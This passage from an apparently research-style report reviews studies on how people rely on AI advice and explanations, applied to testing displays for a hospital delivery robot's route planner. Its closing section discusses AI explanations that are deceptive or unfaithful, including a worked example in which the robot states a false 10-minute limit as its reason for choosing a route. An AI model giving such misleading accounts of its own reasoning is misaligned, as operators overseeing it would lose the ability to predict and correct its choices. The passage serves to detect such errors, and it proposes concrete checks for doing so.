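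*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, and people didn't become measurably worse at overriding wrong advice. The researchers warn that this doesn't show explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

People can also err in the other direction. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. People who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, so people were reluctant to change their minds and not very good at knowing when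 to. Sensitivity showed no clear pattern of improvement in 16 further conditions with explanations.

A few designs have reduced over-reliance on AI. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on cognitive forcing, which limits access to the AI's recommendation so that people have to think for themselves. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance in decisions about healthy food, but participants found it more demanding. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong.

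Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and the AI each decide alone, with a second person deciding when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and those second people rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time. The method improves accuracy by accepting more right answers, so it would suit the hospital poorly if the main concern is approving a dangerous plan.

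### What may account for the differences

Sukkerd and colleagues' result converts to roughly 0.7 standard deviations, about eight times Haag's average. Their explanations probably worked better because the alternatives gave people new facts. In a typical classification study, the explanation shows which features of a case led to the AI's answer, when people can already see those features. Guo and colleagues point out that such an explanation gives a perfectly rational person no new information.

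Participants' self-reports fit this account. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they also had an explanation. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the evidence.

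Feedback may also matter. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same research. Where people received explanations but never learned whether their answers were right, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No study had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

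Some experiments also leave people little to contribute. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so it would be hard for anyone to do better than always agreeing with the AI. An operator has more to contribute, because the planner doesn't know the operator's preferences. Haag's analysis covered only classification tasks, so the small average effect it found may not apply to plans.

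### Preferences, participants and time

Assigned preferences make scoring easy, but real operators rarely have a cost profile, and they may weigh a collision differently on different days.

The hospital could ask operators for a range and score only the plans where every value in the range gives the same answer. If an operator values avoiding a collision at between 170 and 250 minutes, and avoiding a private room at one minute, Long is the best route throughout. If the range is 120 to 200, the best route could be Middle or Long, and the test should leave that plan out. Leaving out the closest decisions makes the test easier than real work. The hospital could also let operators study all four routes at leisure and choose one, then test weeks later whether they make the same choice from the live display. Assigned preferences seem best for comparing displays, and operators' own preferences for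 checking the best display before the robots go into service.

Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than trained operators, but they don't know the building or its routines. But trained participants won't necessarily produce different results. In a dataset of dermatologists' diagnoses, Berger, Analytis and colleagues found no improvement from adding explanations to advice. It would be sensible to eliminate weak displays with lay participants first, then test the remaining one or two with the hospital's own staff.

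Most experiments are also short. According to Berger, Burton and colleagues, the typical study had one session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback. Such a study can't show whether operators learn to use an explanation or stop reading it after a month. The hospital could mix a few test plans into each week's work, prevent the robot from carrying them out, and tell operators afterwards whether they judged the plans correctly. Operators would learn much less from ordinary deliveries, because collisions are rare on every route.

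### Checking the explanation against the planner

All of these tests could go well with an explanation that is false. Danry and colleagues had 589 people rate 20 statements as true or false, then revise their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict. False explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than a wrong verdict alone. People found explanations less credible when the reasoning didn't support the conclusion, but a false explanation can be perfectly logical. Suppose the robot gives this reason:

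> I chose Middle because it is the safest route that takes 10 minutes or less.

Middle is the safest such route, so the stated facts are correct. But the planner has no 10-minute limit and chose Middle by its weighted sum. If the lifts are slow and Middle takes 10.5 minutes, an operator who believes this reason will expect the robot to take Direct, which is then the only route under 10 minutes. With the hospital's weights, the weighted sums are now 14.5 for Middle, 16 for Direct, 13.5 for Detour and 13 for Long, so the robot takes Long.

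The designer can look for such errors before any operator sees the explanation:

1. Compare every figure in the text with the planner's output.
2. For each alternative, check that the text mentions every objective on which it beats the chosen plan.
3. Change the model in a way that should matter if the stated reason is true, run the planner again and see whether its choice changes as the reason implies.
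4. If a language model writes the text, as in Fouilhé and colleagues' system, repeat the checks on its final wording.

Only the third check detects the false 10-minute limit. It requires more work than the others because somebody has to think of a change for which the true and false reasons would lead to different choices. The same change also makes a good prediction question for operators.

The hospital can also include a few false explanations in the user test and tell participants about them afterwards. If operators rate the false 10-minute explanation as highly as the true one, the hospital shouldn't treat high ratings as a sign of understanding.
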